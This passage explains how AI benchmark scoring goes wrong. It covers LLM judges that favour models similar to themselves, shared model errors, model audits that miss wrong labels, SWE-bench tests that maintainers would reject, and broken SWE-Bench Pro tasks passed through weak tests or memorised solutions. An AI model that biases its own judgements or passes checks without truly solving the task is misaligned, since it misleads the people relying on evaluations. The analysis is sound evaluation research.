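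The judges' scores correlated strongly with how similar each model was to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Much of this was because more accurate models also resembled the judges more closely. After the team controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained and were statistically significant for all nine judges. The team measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions, which may not fully reflect how well a model answers in its own words, so the real preference could be somewhat weaker. But the evidence suggests that judges give similar models higher scores and can change how the models rank.

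Goel and colleagues used models that are now old, but they found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Results for newer models suggest that shared mistakes remain a problem. On 307 difficult items in the word-meaning study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 matched the lexicographers' majority answer only 65% to 68% of the time, yet pairs of these models gave the same answer on about 79% of the items on average. A typical pair must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least one item in nine.

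A judge can also miss faults in the benchmark itself. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs. A human annotator considered 10% of 140 labels to be wrong. The two models agreed that the label was wrong for only one of those images. The annotator may have made mistakes too, but a model audit that finds few errors is weak evidence that the labels are good.

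### Automated tests and human reviewers of code

Coding benchmarks usually check a program by running tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the tests for that problem. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this standard with the judgement of the projects' maintainers.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so the researchers divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

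After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points higher on average with the automated tests than with the maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. If the score is meant to show how often a project would accept a model's work, the score from the tests is considerably too high.

Only part of the gap comes from failures to fix the problem. The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't work or broke other code, but others for poor style. The models also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

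The tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, found about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, which lowers the score of a model that solves the problem differently. Others checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers chose insufficient checking as the most common fault for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the automated audit.

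The ceiling test also applies here. The best score on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%. The automated audit classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken and the human reviewers classed 34.1%, so a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score between 66% and 73%. The best model must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% of the benchmark by the audit's count, or 14% by the reviewers' count.

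Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to satisfy an overly strict test. Others may be incomplete solutions that passed a weak test. A model could also have seen the original solution during training, a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Experienced programmers could distinguish the first two cases by reviewing the passing solutions. To check for memorisation, an evaluator could look for details in those solutions that the model could not have inferred from the instructions or the surrounding code.
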